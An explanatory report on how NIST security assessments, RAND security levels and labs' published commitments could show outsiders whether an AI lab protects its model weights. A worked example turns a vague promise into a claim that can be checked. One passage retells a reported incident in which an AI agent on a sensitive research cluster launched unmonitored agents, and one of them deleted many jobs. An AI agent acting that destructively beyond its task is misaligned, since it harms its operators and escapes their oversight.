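# Security assessment and continuous monitoring as evidence that an AI lab protects its model weights

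## Why outsiders cannot easily tell whether weights are protected

A security assessment is a structured check of whether an organization's safeguards exist and work. Continuous monitoring means gathering security information often enough for the people in charge to act on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, publishes detailed procedures for both, written chiefly for federal agencies, whose own officials have to decide whether a computer system is safe enough to run. Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar decision about their model weights, the files that hold a trained model. But a theft of weights could hurt people outside the company, so regulators, customers, insurers and foreign governments may also want to know how well the company guards them, even though they don't run its systems.

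### What a thief gets from one file

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, arranged in huge matrices, that a computer multiplies with the user's input. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the outputs improve. The finished numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND, argues that labs should treat the weights as their most important secret. Most later work on the subject uses the study's vocabulary. Producing weights takes chips, data and years of research, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that work and expense. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024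 prices. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

Model weights are more immediately useful to a thief than other AI secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of stolen research ideas, points out that a training technique is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

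The lab also loses control over how people use the model. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the copy on machines the company cannot monitor and remove the refusals with some further training. The lab cannot undo the loss. It can cancel a stolen password or replace a leaked encryption key, but training a new model does not disable the stolen copy. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

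Both leaks became known because the files appeared online. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

### Why silence proves little

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, so nothing goes missing. Any traces of the theft are in network records and access logs that only the lab holds. A skilled intruder may tamper with those records, which is presumably why RAND's benchmark for its second-highest security level includes protecting the monitoring logs in hardware.

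Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes, so RAND expected an unauthorized copy to be easier to spot or block than the theft of a short document. But this helps only if the lab monitors the connection the thief uses, and RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software and badly configured access rules, paying bribes, planting job candidates, wiretapping, and reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

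The public record of attacks is a poor guide to how often the most sophisticated ones succeed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Counting only detected attacks therefore underestimates the danger. An outsider also can't tell from a lab's report of "no known theft" whether the lab is well defended, because a lab that had lost its weights without noticing could honestly report the same thing.

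### RAND's scales of attackers and defenses

Since no lab can be secure against everybody, a claim of protection has to name the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now write WSL for the weight levels, to keep them apart from a new scale for research ideas.)

| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
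|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely stop them |
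| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them | SL4: can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them |

The wording in the right-hand column is deliberately weaker toward the bottom. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. OC4 attacks, by contrast, are routine for the top cyber nations, which can each mount more than 100 a year.

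The scheme rests on expert judgment. RAND's team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The team then generally placed a defensive measure in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it counters. The scores roughly reflect the center of opinion and are not calculated averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

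### Three estimates and no way to check them

Public statements about where the leading labs stand on this scale are scarce, and the ones that exist give little or no evidence.

Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from labs, government and data center companies. In a talk dated 30 May 2025 (*Security*), Thiergart (2025) placed most frontier labs somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. A few very advanced labs might have started on parts of SL4, and some still seemed to be much lower. Thiergart said that this was a personal estimate and that the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".

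Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, stated more flatly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company was meeting SL3. The paper went online in July 2025, but its title page is dated September 2024 and it refers to GPT-5 and Claude 4 as future models, so the claim probably describes the labs of 2024. Belfield cites RAND for the definition of the levels but gives no source for the claim about the companies.

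The newest of the three is from Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published on 21 May 2026 in the IAPS newsletter *The Attack Surface*, Bearman (2026) called the labs' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3, again without giving a source for the rating.

In order of date, the three estimates place the labs below SL3, approaching it, and roughly at it. This may reflect steady improvement, or the three writers may have used different thresholds for SL3. Thiergart and Belfield may not even disagree, since a lab that is still getting to SL3 has not met it. Thiergart, who works with security staff from the labs, is probably the best informed of the three, but a regulator who relied on that estimate would still be taking one person's word for it.

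Known incidents give outsiders only limited evidence about whether weights are protected. Bearman lists several at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In the most serious, in April, a group of unauthorized users reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. In March a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the same model early, and the company had exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake. Bearman takes these incidents as signs of a low security baseline. That is a fair reading of the company's general habits, but no one copied weights in any of the incidents as Bearman describes them. The same habits might extend to how the company protects its weights, or the weights might have separate and much stricter protection, and an outsider cannot tell which.

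Part of the difficulty is that RAND defines each security level by whether attackers of a given class would probably fail, and few outsiders will ever see such an attempt. RAND also lists concrete measures for each level as an estimated minimum, but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that deciding which real systems conform is difficult and even controversial.

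Assessors could disagree about how to rate Anthropic's limits on outgoing data. According to Bearman, the company described in February 2026 how it caps the rate at which data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to move a large file. It enforces the cap through the network, whereas the SL4 benchmark calls for a limit in hardware. One assessor might count this as progress toward SL4, and another might count it as an SL4 measure the company lacks. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it. Taken literally, this rule puts a lab with several SL4 measures and one missing SL2 measure at SL1, which is surely not what most people mean when they rate a lab.

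A second difficulty is that strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. RAND gives the example of a system with thorough defenses and a forgotten, less secure second copy of the weights, which a thief could take instead. An outsider cannot rule this out by inspecting the servers they are told about, even if all of them are well run. They would need to know everywhere the weights have ever gone.

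Labs publish security commitments, but these give outsiders little to measure a lab against. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, note that the commitments are not legally binding and that labs differ in which standards they draw on and how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the policies of twelve developers and found the promises so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, because a full description of a lab's defenses would help attackers. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share.

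### Evidence made for insiders

Labs cite standards such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls now in its fifth revision. A control is a single safeguard or requirement. The least privilege control, for instance, requires an organization to give each user only the access their tasks require. The catalog contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements to controls, in 20 families that include personnel security, physical protection and supply chains. An organization adopts only some of them. It starts from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach could do, and adds or removes controls to suit the system.

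Many controls also leave blanks for the organization to fill in. The account management control requires periodic reviews of user accounts but lets the organization choose the period, so one lab could satisfy it with weekly reviews and another with yearly ones. The catalog covers computer systems in general, so someone has to work out what it requires for weights. The SL5 Task Force has begun to do this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written as an overlay, which is a published set of changes to a control baseline.

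NIST's Risk Management Framework has seven steps for using the catalog. An organization prepares, categorizes its system by the harm a failure could cause, selects controls and implements them. It then assesses the controls, authorizes the system to operate and monitors it from then on.

In the assess step, assessors check whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" (NIST, *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, 2016). They write a plan, get it approved, carry out the checks using SP 800-53A as a guide, and report their findings. The organization fixes some of the defects and schedules work on the rest in a plan of action and milestones.

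These papers go to the authorizing official, a senior person in the same organization who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and is accountable for that decision. Systems change afterward as staff leave and engineers install new software, so the monitor step (see SP 800-137 for guidance) gives the official updated information. The official can then let the authorization stand, attach conditions or withdraw it.

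Suppose a lab had the computers that store its weights assessed and continuously monitored, and the assessors reported that reviews of user accounts were three months late. The authorizing official could ask whose accounts these were, check the access logs, and learn that a second barrier also protected the weights. The official might also know that a research team kept another copy of the weights on machines the lab had left outside the assessed system. An insurer who read the same report would learn only that the reviews were late, and an insurer is more likely to receive a short summary than the full report.

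The two readers may also want different things. NIST expects an authorizing official to consider harm to other organizations and to the country, but it leaves the judgment to someone inside the company who also has to ship products and control costs. RAND identified this problem in AI security generally, where one team's idiosyncratic view of the risk can have consequences far beyond the company.

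NIST's procedures produce much of what an outsider would want to know, including named safeguards, recorded checks, acknowledged defects and repair dates. But this evidence is written for insiders, who can see everything and question the staff directly. It is unclear whether it can persuade an outsider with little access, and the answer may differ between a regulator with the power to inspect and a customer who receives a certificate.

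## Turning a lab's promise into claims that can be checked

Assessors can't test a promise like "We protect our weights" because it doesn't specify what would count as failure. They need to know which files the lab means, which attackers it expects to stop or which safeguards it runs, where the files are, and on what date all this was true. Published promises usually leave out some of these details.

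OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's makes a good case study because it has a public changelog going back to 2023 and because outsiders have argued with the company's staff about what its wording means.

### What Anthropic has promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

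Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale of safeguards. The protections include filters on dangerous requests and "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic says the details may change, but the measures will stay at least as robust.

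Holding the company to this requires a baseline. The obvious one is Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which dates from when the company first applied the standard to a model. But the policy has no rule for comparing one set of controls with another, so if Anthropic replaced one safeguard with another, it would decide for itself whether the new set was as robust as the old.

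Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are worded more strongly. Once models can stand in for world-leading weapons specialists, or automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". This specifies an attacker, because RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The research institute GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to present some of them as its own commitments. Anthropic still makes a few conditional promises. For example, if it had a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained.

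Anthropic also publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it does not regard them as hard commitments. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 1, 2027. An outsider would need the list, and a number for "strong majority", to tell whether it succeeded. Public dates are still useful because they reveal delays that outsiders would not otherwise know about. In May 2026, for example, the company moved the first phase of its long-range security research from May 15 to September 30 and gave its reasons.

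The current policy does not list the attackers that the ASL-3 protections should stop, but earlier versions did. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post by Habryka on the forum LessWrong, quotes the older list. The list covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

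In May 2025, the month it activated the protections, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 covers, meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The company reasoned that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from a theft. The exclusion makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 in one respect, though readers may assume from the matching numbers that the two are equivalent. RAND's third class of attacker includes an employee with real access, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

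The most specific public wording is in the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The August 2026 report has an appendix on weight security, which the security blog rud.is summarizes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the appendix, Anthropic says it designed the protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. The company adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

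The appendix lists ten controls, and some are much easier to check than others. One requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which an assessor could test in an afternoon. Another, "network segmentation", is harder to check because it means dividing a network into separated parts, which could describe almost any arrangement. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls they apply to.

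Anthropic's policy requires the company to either keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or report noteworthy changes. This is probably the easiest of these promises to check. For example, dropping two-person approval for access to weights would break the promise unless Anthropic announced the change.

### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

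The penalties therefore depend heavily on wording that the developer chooses. A company that promises two-person approval for every access to its weights can be caught breaking that promise, whereas a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to enforce. Lawyers will presumably notice that the vaguer promise is safer to publish.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly (2025), unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it for years without meeting that condition.

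| Promise or duty | Attacker named | Control named | Test or date | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Only in other documents | No | No | A clear weakening, with Anthropic as judge |
| Security near SL4 for the most dangerous models | Yes, through RAND | No | No | Nothing in most circumstances, since it is advice |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | No | On the list | July 1, 2027 | Missing the date, for a reader who has the list |
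| Follow the Risk Report or report changes | Yes | Ten | Reports every three to six months | An unreported change that matters |
| SB 53: publish a framework and keep to it | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | In force since January 2026 | Depends on the developer's wording |
| SB 53: report critical incidents | No | No | 15 days | Hiding a theft that led to injury or death |

None of these commits a lab to a particular test of whether someone could take the weights.

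### Claims about attackers and claims about controls

Suppose a lab claims that it would stop OC3 attackers, the crime syndicates and insiders in RAND's third class. No list of safeguards can prove this, because the attackers may use a route that none of the safeguards covers. The lab would have to hire skilled people to attempt a theft with about as much money and time as OC3 attackers would have. It would also need an argument that the routes the testers didn't try are closed.

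The claim "We meet the high baseline" is different because an assessor can check it against the controls in NIST's strictest baseline. A missing control refutes the claim unless the lab has openly removed it. An outsider still has to ask which controls the lab removed when it adapted the baseline, how it filled in the blanks that the controls leave, and which computers the claim covers. A lab might also satisfy every control and still lose its weights.

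Anthropic has moved toward claims about attackers. In October 2024 it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to specify overall standards instead of particular safeguards. It now says that fixing a list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should make and which attackers it should cover. An Anthropic employee replying to Habryka made a similar criticism of the detail in the older policy, arguing that it is hard to know in advance what will reduce risk the most.

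Lists of controls age quickly, and a lab should not keep an obsolete safeguard just because it once promised to. But without a list, outsiders have nothing fixed to inspect. A lab could instead commit to stopping a specified attacker and publish a dated list of the controls it currently uses to do so. It could then change the controls at any time, provided it announced the change and explained why the same attacker would still fail.

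### Two unfinished sets of criteria for AI

A lab that wants to make claims about its controls needs a version of the catalog that covers model weights. Two groups are each writing one as an overlay.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's standard, from March 2026, is the further along of the two. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues print NIST's text and then add guidance for AI labs, sometimes filling in details that NIST leaves open. NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data and to run tests as often as it chooses. The draft's guidance for this control is to keep the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

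The draft does not set the size of the cap on outgoing bandwidth, which determines how quickly the weights could be copied out. A two-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, would take under two days to copy at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home internet connection, and about 185 days at one megabit per second. A lab could truthfully say "We limit outgoing bandwidth" with either cap. The draft also lets the lab decide how often to run exfiltration tests.

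The ten control families in the draft include access control, personnel security, physical protection and supply chains. They do not include the catalog's family for assessing and monitoring controls (CA), which contains penetration testing, or its family for audit logs (AU). The draft omits these because Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They say a lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map in later versions, starting from the Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems. Until then, a lab could truthfully claim to follow version 0.1 without committing to the catalog's requirements on logging or control assessment.

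It may be some time before any lab can make even that claim. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its host organization expects labs on their present course to automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. For now, the overlay is more useful as a source of precise wording than as a standard for labs to meet.

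NIST's own overlays are at an earlier stage. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no full draft. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The page lists five planned use cases. Four concern organizations that use or adapt AI, and the fifth covers security controls for developers.

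In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when machinery will fail or screen job applicants. Its proposed controls include continuous monitoring, penetration testing and event logging, which the SL5 draft leaves out. The outline is written for organizations that have rated their AI system as moderate impact and already have the moderate baseline in place.

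That assumption fits poorly with a lab that says its models could help someone cause a catastrophe, though it makes sense for a company sorting résumés. Such a lab would seem to need the high baseline. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. If it is carried over into the volume for developers, a lab's claim that it follows the NIST overlay could mean less than an insurer or regulator thinks.

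### Finding every copy

A set of controls applies to a particular group of computers, and the edge of that group is the system boundary. For model weights, it is safer to draw the boundary by tracing where the weight file has gone than by the usual method of starting from a managed system, such as the servers that handle customer requests.

Copies of the model's weights will be stored in many places. During training, engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. A checkpoint from near the end of training may be almost as valuable as the finished model. There are more copies in backups and on the research clusters where staff run experiments. Engineers also make compressed versions that run on fewer chips, and these are easier to steal because they are smaller. Cloud partners hold further copies in buildings that the lab doesn't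 own.

The SL5 draft requires any system that needs direct access to the weights to be inside an enclave, whether it trains, runs or fine-tunes the model or studies its internal workings. Transfers too large for the bandwidth cap have to travel on encrypted physical media, so a careful inventory would also include disks in transit.

SP 800-53 has a control for this problem, called information location. An organization names a type of information, documents which components store and process it, records who has access to them, and keeps track of changes. A lab that named "all copies of the weights of Model M, including checkpoints and compressed versions" would have the start of an inventory. Assessors should verify the inventory, for example by comparing it with storage records, logs of training jobs that write checkpoints, and records of large transfers. A file that appears in any of these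 records but not in the inventory counts as a finding.

Research machines deserve particular attention because labs tend to run them more loosely. In an incident from the August Risk Report, as rud.is retells it, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the other agents that the first one launched. One of those agents deleted many jobs, and people found out because of the damage. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents touched weights, but an assessor who had looked only at well-monitored systems would have missed the cluster.

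When a lab keeps its weights in a partner's cloud, it is also unclear who counts as an outsider. Habryka noticed that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams while keeping its weights in the data centers of very large technology companies. With an executive's approval, such a company's own spies could get physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections extended to every cloud environment. Another Anthropic employee replied that the scenario was out of scope, because people with such access were insiders and the company had excluded sophisticated insiders.

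Habryka estimated that this reading put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. But the policy's definition referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader, and the employee could not explain why the company chose that wording.

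Habryka considered such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that one of the three big cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. More importantly, two informed people read the same published promise and disagreed about whether it covered the staff of the companies that house the weights. The current policy doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't define "insider".

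### Checking the wrong thing

Even with a good inventory, assessors may judge a whole lab by examining only a part or a simplified version of it, such as one component tested in isolation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want audits to cover internal use of models, information security and company decision-making as well as released products, because a model can do harm without ever being released.

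Assessors can easily make this error with weights by auditing the best-run system. A lab will naturally offer them the cluster with tidy records and an experienced team. A pass is evidence about that cluster only, and a thief would choose a different one. Sampling helps only if the assessors draw the sample themselves from a complete inventory of systems.

Strict controls on who can use a product also don't necessarily protect its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Customer checks and filters limit who can use the unrestricted version over the internet, but they don't stop a thief, who could take the file from a server running either product and leave the filters behind. An assessor who looked only at the controls on Mythos 5 would miss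 the servers for Fable 5, which hold the same weights.

Certificates can cause the same confusion. A customer may read that an independent firm has examined a lab's chat service and infer that the weights are safe, even though the firm may have looked only at how the service handles customer data.

### A worked example

A lab might promise to "maintain strong security controls for our most capable models" and then want to turn that promise into a claim an assessor could reject.

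The lab starts by choosing Model M, an unreleased model that only its own researchers use, as the asset to protect. The weights take up two terabytes, or half a terabyte when compressed. The claim has to cover the compressed version, because a thief with access to the full file might be able to compress it before sending it out.

The lab assumes its attacker is the outside team in RAND's OC3 class, made up of ten experienced professionals with $1 million. RAND gives the team "several months", which the lab sets at six. RAND's class also includes insiders, but this lab does not think it can stop them, so it has to define them and exclude them openly. It defines an insider as anyone, at the lab or at a cloud partner, who can log in to a machine holding the weights or physically reach one. Because it excludes insiders, the lab can't call itself SL3.

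The boundary is an inventory of six places, including checkpoints and backups. An attacker with six months could take half a terabyte unless the bandwidth cap keeps outgoing traffic below about 250 kilobits per second. The cap must apply to the combined traffic from all six places, since a thief inside several of them could take a different piece of the file from each. It allows roughly 8,000 tokens of plain text a second, which might be enough for a research team but is far too little for a popular public service. If the lab released Model M, it would need a different claim and different evidence.

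The finished version might read:

> On March 1, 2027, copies of Model M's weights existed only in the six places on the attached inventory. Ten experienced professionals with $1 million, six months, and no help from insiders as defined here would probably have failed to remove a usable copy from any of them. Total outgoing traffic from the six places could not exceed 250 kilobits per second. This claim lapses on September 1, 2027, or earlier if the lab adds a location or raises the cap.

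The last sentence follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions stop being true. If a claim has no end date, people may rely on it for too long.

The lab also has to say in advance what would refute the claim. Because the claim says "probably", the lab could dismiss a successful test attack as bad luck. So it agrees that the claim fails if a test team working within the limits gets out a dummy file the size of the compressed weights even once. The claim also fails if an assessor measures traffic above the cap, or if anyone finds a seventh copy, even one that no thief has touched.

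## Assessing the controls with SP 800-53A

The dummy-file test in the claim about Model M would show whether one team could get the weights out, but not which controls stopped the team or whether the others were working. Assessors find that out by checking controls one at a time, and NIST's manual for doing so is SP 800-53A.

The current edition of SP 800-53A, Revision 5, dates from January 2022 (NIST, 2022). The latest update, Release 5.2.0 of August 27, 2025, mainly concerns software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (NIST, 2016, updated July 2026) lists the controls that changed, which do not include least privilege. Older guides may still follow Revision 4, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2014), which NIST withdrew in January 2023.

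NIST's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (SP 800-171A Revision 3; Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the same method to contractors and other organizations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. It is closer to an AI lab's situation than SP 800-53A because it assumes a customer who wants proof. The official who decides whether the organization complies may work for a different one. A lab's own commercial weights would not normally count as government information, so a lab that used these procedures for its weights would be applying them to something they were not written to cover.

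### From the plan to the findings

An assessment has four phases: preparing, planning, carrying out the checks and reporting. During preparation, the organization sets the scope and timetable, picks the assessors and gives them documents such as network designs and earlier audits. The assessors then write an assessment plan. They take the list of controls from the system security plan, the organization's description of its system and safeguards, and choose a procedure for each. They adjust the procedures to fit the system, combine checks that overlap, and ask the organization to approve the assessment plan.

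A server that the lab left out of that description will usually be missing from the assessment too. The lab also approves the assessment plan, so it knows beforehand where the assessors will look and how thoroughly.

Some safeguards, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data like the one in the SL5 Task Force's draft, need checks that NIST's procedures don't include. *800-53a*, a set of online notes that copies much of the standard, includes a planning step in which assessors develop extra procedures for anything the catalog doesn't cover.

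Assessors usually don't recheck safeguards that a system shares with the rest of the company. If every department uses the same login service, one team assesses it once, and the assessors of the weight cluster only confirm that the cluster uses it. This confirmation is essential because a research cluster with its own local passwords gets no benefit from the shared service, however well run it is.

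The checks are built around determination statements, which are single sentences that an assessor can find to be true or not. Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for least privilege has eight. For three of them, the assessor checks only whether the organization has filled in a blank: which security functions it restricts, which security-related information it restricts, and how often it reviews people's privileges. For the other five, the assessor checks whether the organization gives users access only when their work requires it, authorizes access to the restricted functions, authorizes access to the restricted information, reviews privileges on schedule, and removes privileges that people no longer need.

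The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Revision 4 introduced this finer breakdown so that organizations could see which part of a control was weak. When NIST (2021) drafted Revision 5, it asked for comments on writing the blanks into the statements. The detail is useful as long as nobody turns it into a score. A lab that satisfied seven of the eight statements could report 87.5 percent, even if it failed the statement about whether users need their access.

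To decide on a statement, assessors collect evidence from four kinds of object. Specifications are documents, such as an access policy or a network design. Mechanisms are safeguards in hardware or software, such as the permission system on a storage server. Activities are things people do to protect the system, such as reviewing accounts every quarter, and individuals are the people who do them.

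Assessors have three methods for getting evidence from these objects. They can examine an object by reading it, inspecting it or watching it work. They can interview the people involved. Or they can test a mechanism or activity by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

### The report and the repairs

"Satisfied" means that the assessors fully accept that part of the control. "Other than satisfied" can mean that a safeguard failed, but Ross and Pillitteri also use it when the assessors could not get enough information to decide. An insurer should treat these cases differently, because a permission system that let the wrong person in has a known defect that the lab can repair, while one that the assessors never got to see could be in any condition.

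The people who run the system see the findings before the report is final. According to *800-53a*, they may fix some defects immediately, and the assessors then check the repaired controls again. This helps an agency because its system becomes safer sooner. An outsider worried about theft also needs the earlier findings. Suppose a whole department could copy the weights for a year, and the lab closed the gap a week before the final report. The report might list the control as satisfied even though someone could have stolen the weights months earlier.

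The officials who receive the final report can have a weakness fixed, accept the risk, or transfer some of it, for instance by buying insurance. Planned repairs go into the plan of action and milestones. This may be the most useful document for an outsider, because it shows what the lab thinks is wrong and how long it intends to leave it unfixed. But the plan may omit risks that the officials have accepted, because those need no repair date.

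The number of failed controls is a poor measure of danger. *800-53a* warns that one or even several controls can fail without affecting the protection an organization needs, because other controls do the same job. But a lab could fail a single statement out of hundreds and lose its weights, if that statement concerned who can read a forgotten backup.

### How hard the assessors look

Much of SP 800-53A concerns plans, statements and reports, but testing is one of its three methods. The typical test actions in *800-53a* include trying out access controls, checking configuration settings, testing the devices that control entry to a building, and penetration testing, which also has its own control, CA-8. Examining can also go beyond documents, because an assessor can inspect a mechanism directly.

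An assessment becomes a paper exercise when its planners decide to examine only documents, which NIST's rules allow. Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or objects. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide to applying the procedures, lets organizations choose whatever gives them enough confidence at the lowest cost. Reviewing documents tends to be cheaper, because reading a policy takes an hour, whereas testing permissions on a busy training cluster takes up engineers' time and might interrupt a run worth millions of dollars.

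The plan also sets how rigorous each check will be, in both depth and coverage. Depth is how much detail the assessor goes into, and coverage is the number and type of items the assessor looks at. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST wrote its guide for older revisions, but Revision 5 keeps these three levels.

| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth: reading documents | Look for the required content and obvious errors | Read more closely for the same things | Analyze whether the document is correct, complete and consistent |
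| Depth: watching people and machines | See whether the safeguard appears to work | Investigate actively as well | Add a thorough analysis, which may lead to more observation |
| Depth: interviews | Ask general questions | Go deeper on some subjects | Ask probing questions wherever the answers call for them |
| Depth: testing | Assume no knowledge of how the safeguard works inside | Add more in-depth tests | Use detailed knowledge, such as designs and source code |
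| Coverage | A representative sample | The same, plus particular items that matter | A larger sample, plus particular items that matter |

A basic check aims to establish that a control exists and has no obvious errors, while a comprehensive check should give good reason to think that the control works correctly and will keep doing so.

For testing, the grades also correspond to different assumptions about the attacker. NIST's glossary equates basic testing with *black box testing*, where the tester knows nothing about the inside of the system, and comprehensive testing with *White Box Testing*, where the tester knows a great deal about it. A basic test is therefore a reasonable imitation of an outsider who knows nothing about the lab's systems, but a poor one of the ten professionals in the Model M claim, who have six months to learn how those systems work and might steal the design documents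 during that time.

Depth and coverage are separate choices, and a lab can choose a high level of one and a low level of the other. Assessors could examine a single storage server in great detail and never look at the other five places that hold the weights. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026), Canada's version of Ross and Pillitteri's document, compares this with an organization that fences three-quarters of its perimeter. An assessor who asks whether there is a fence will be told yes, but anyone can walk in through the unfenced quarter.

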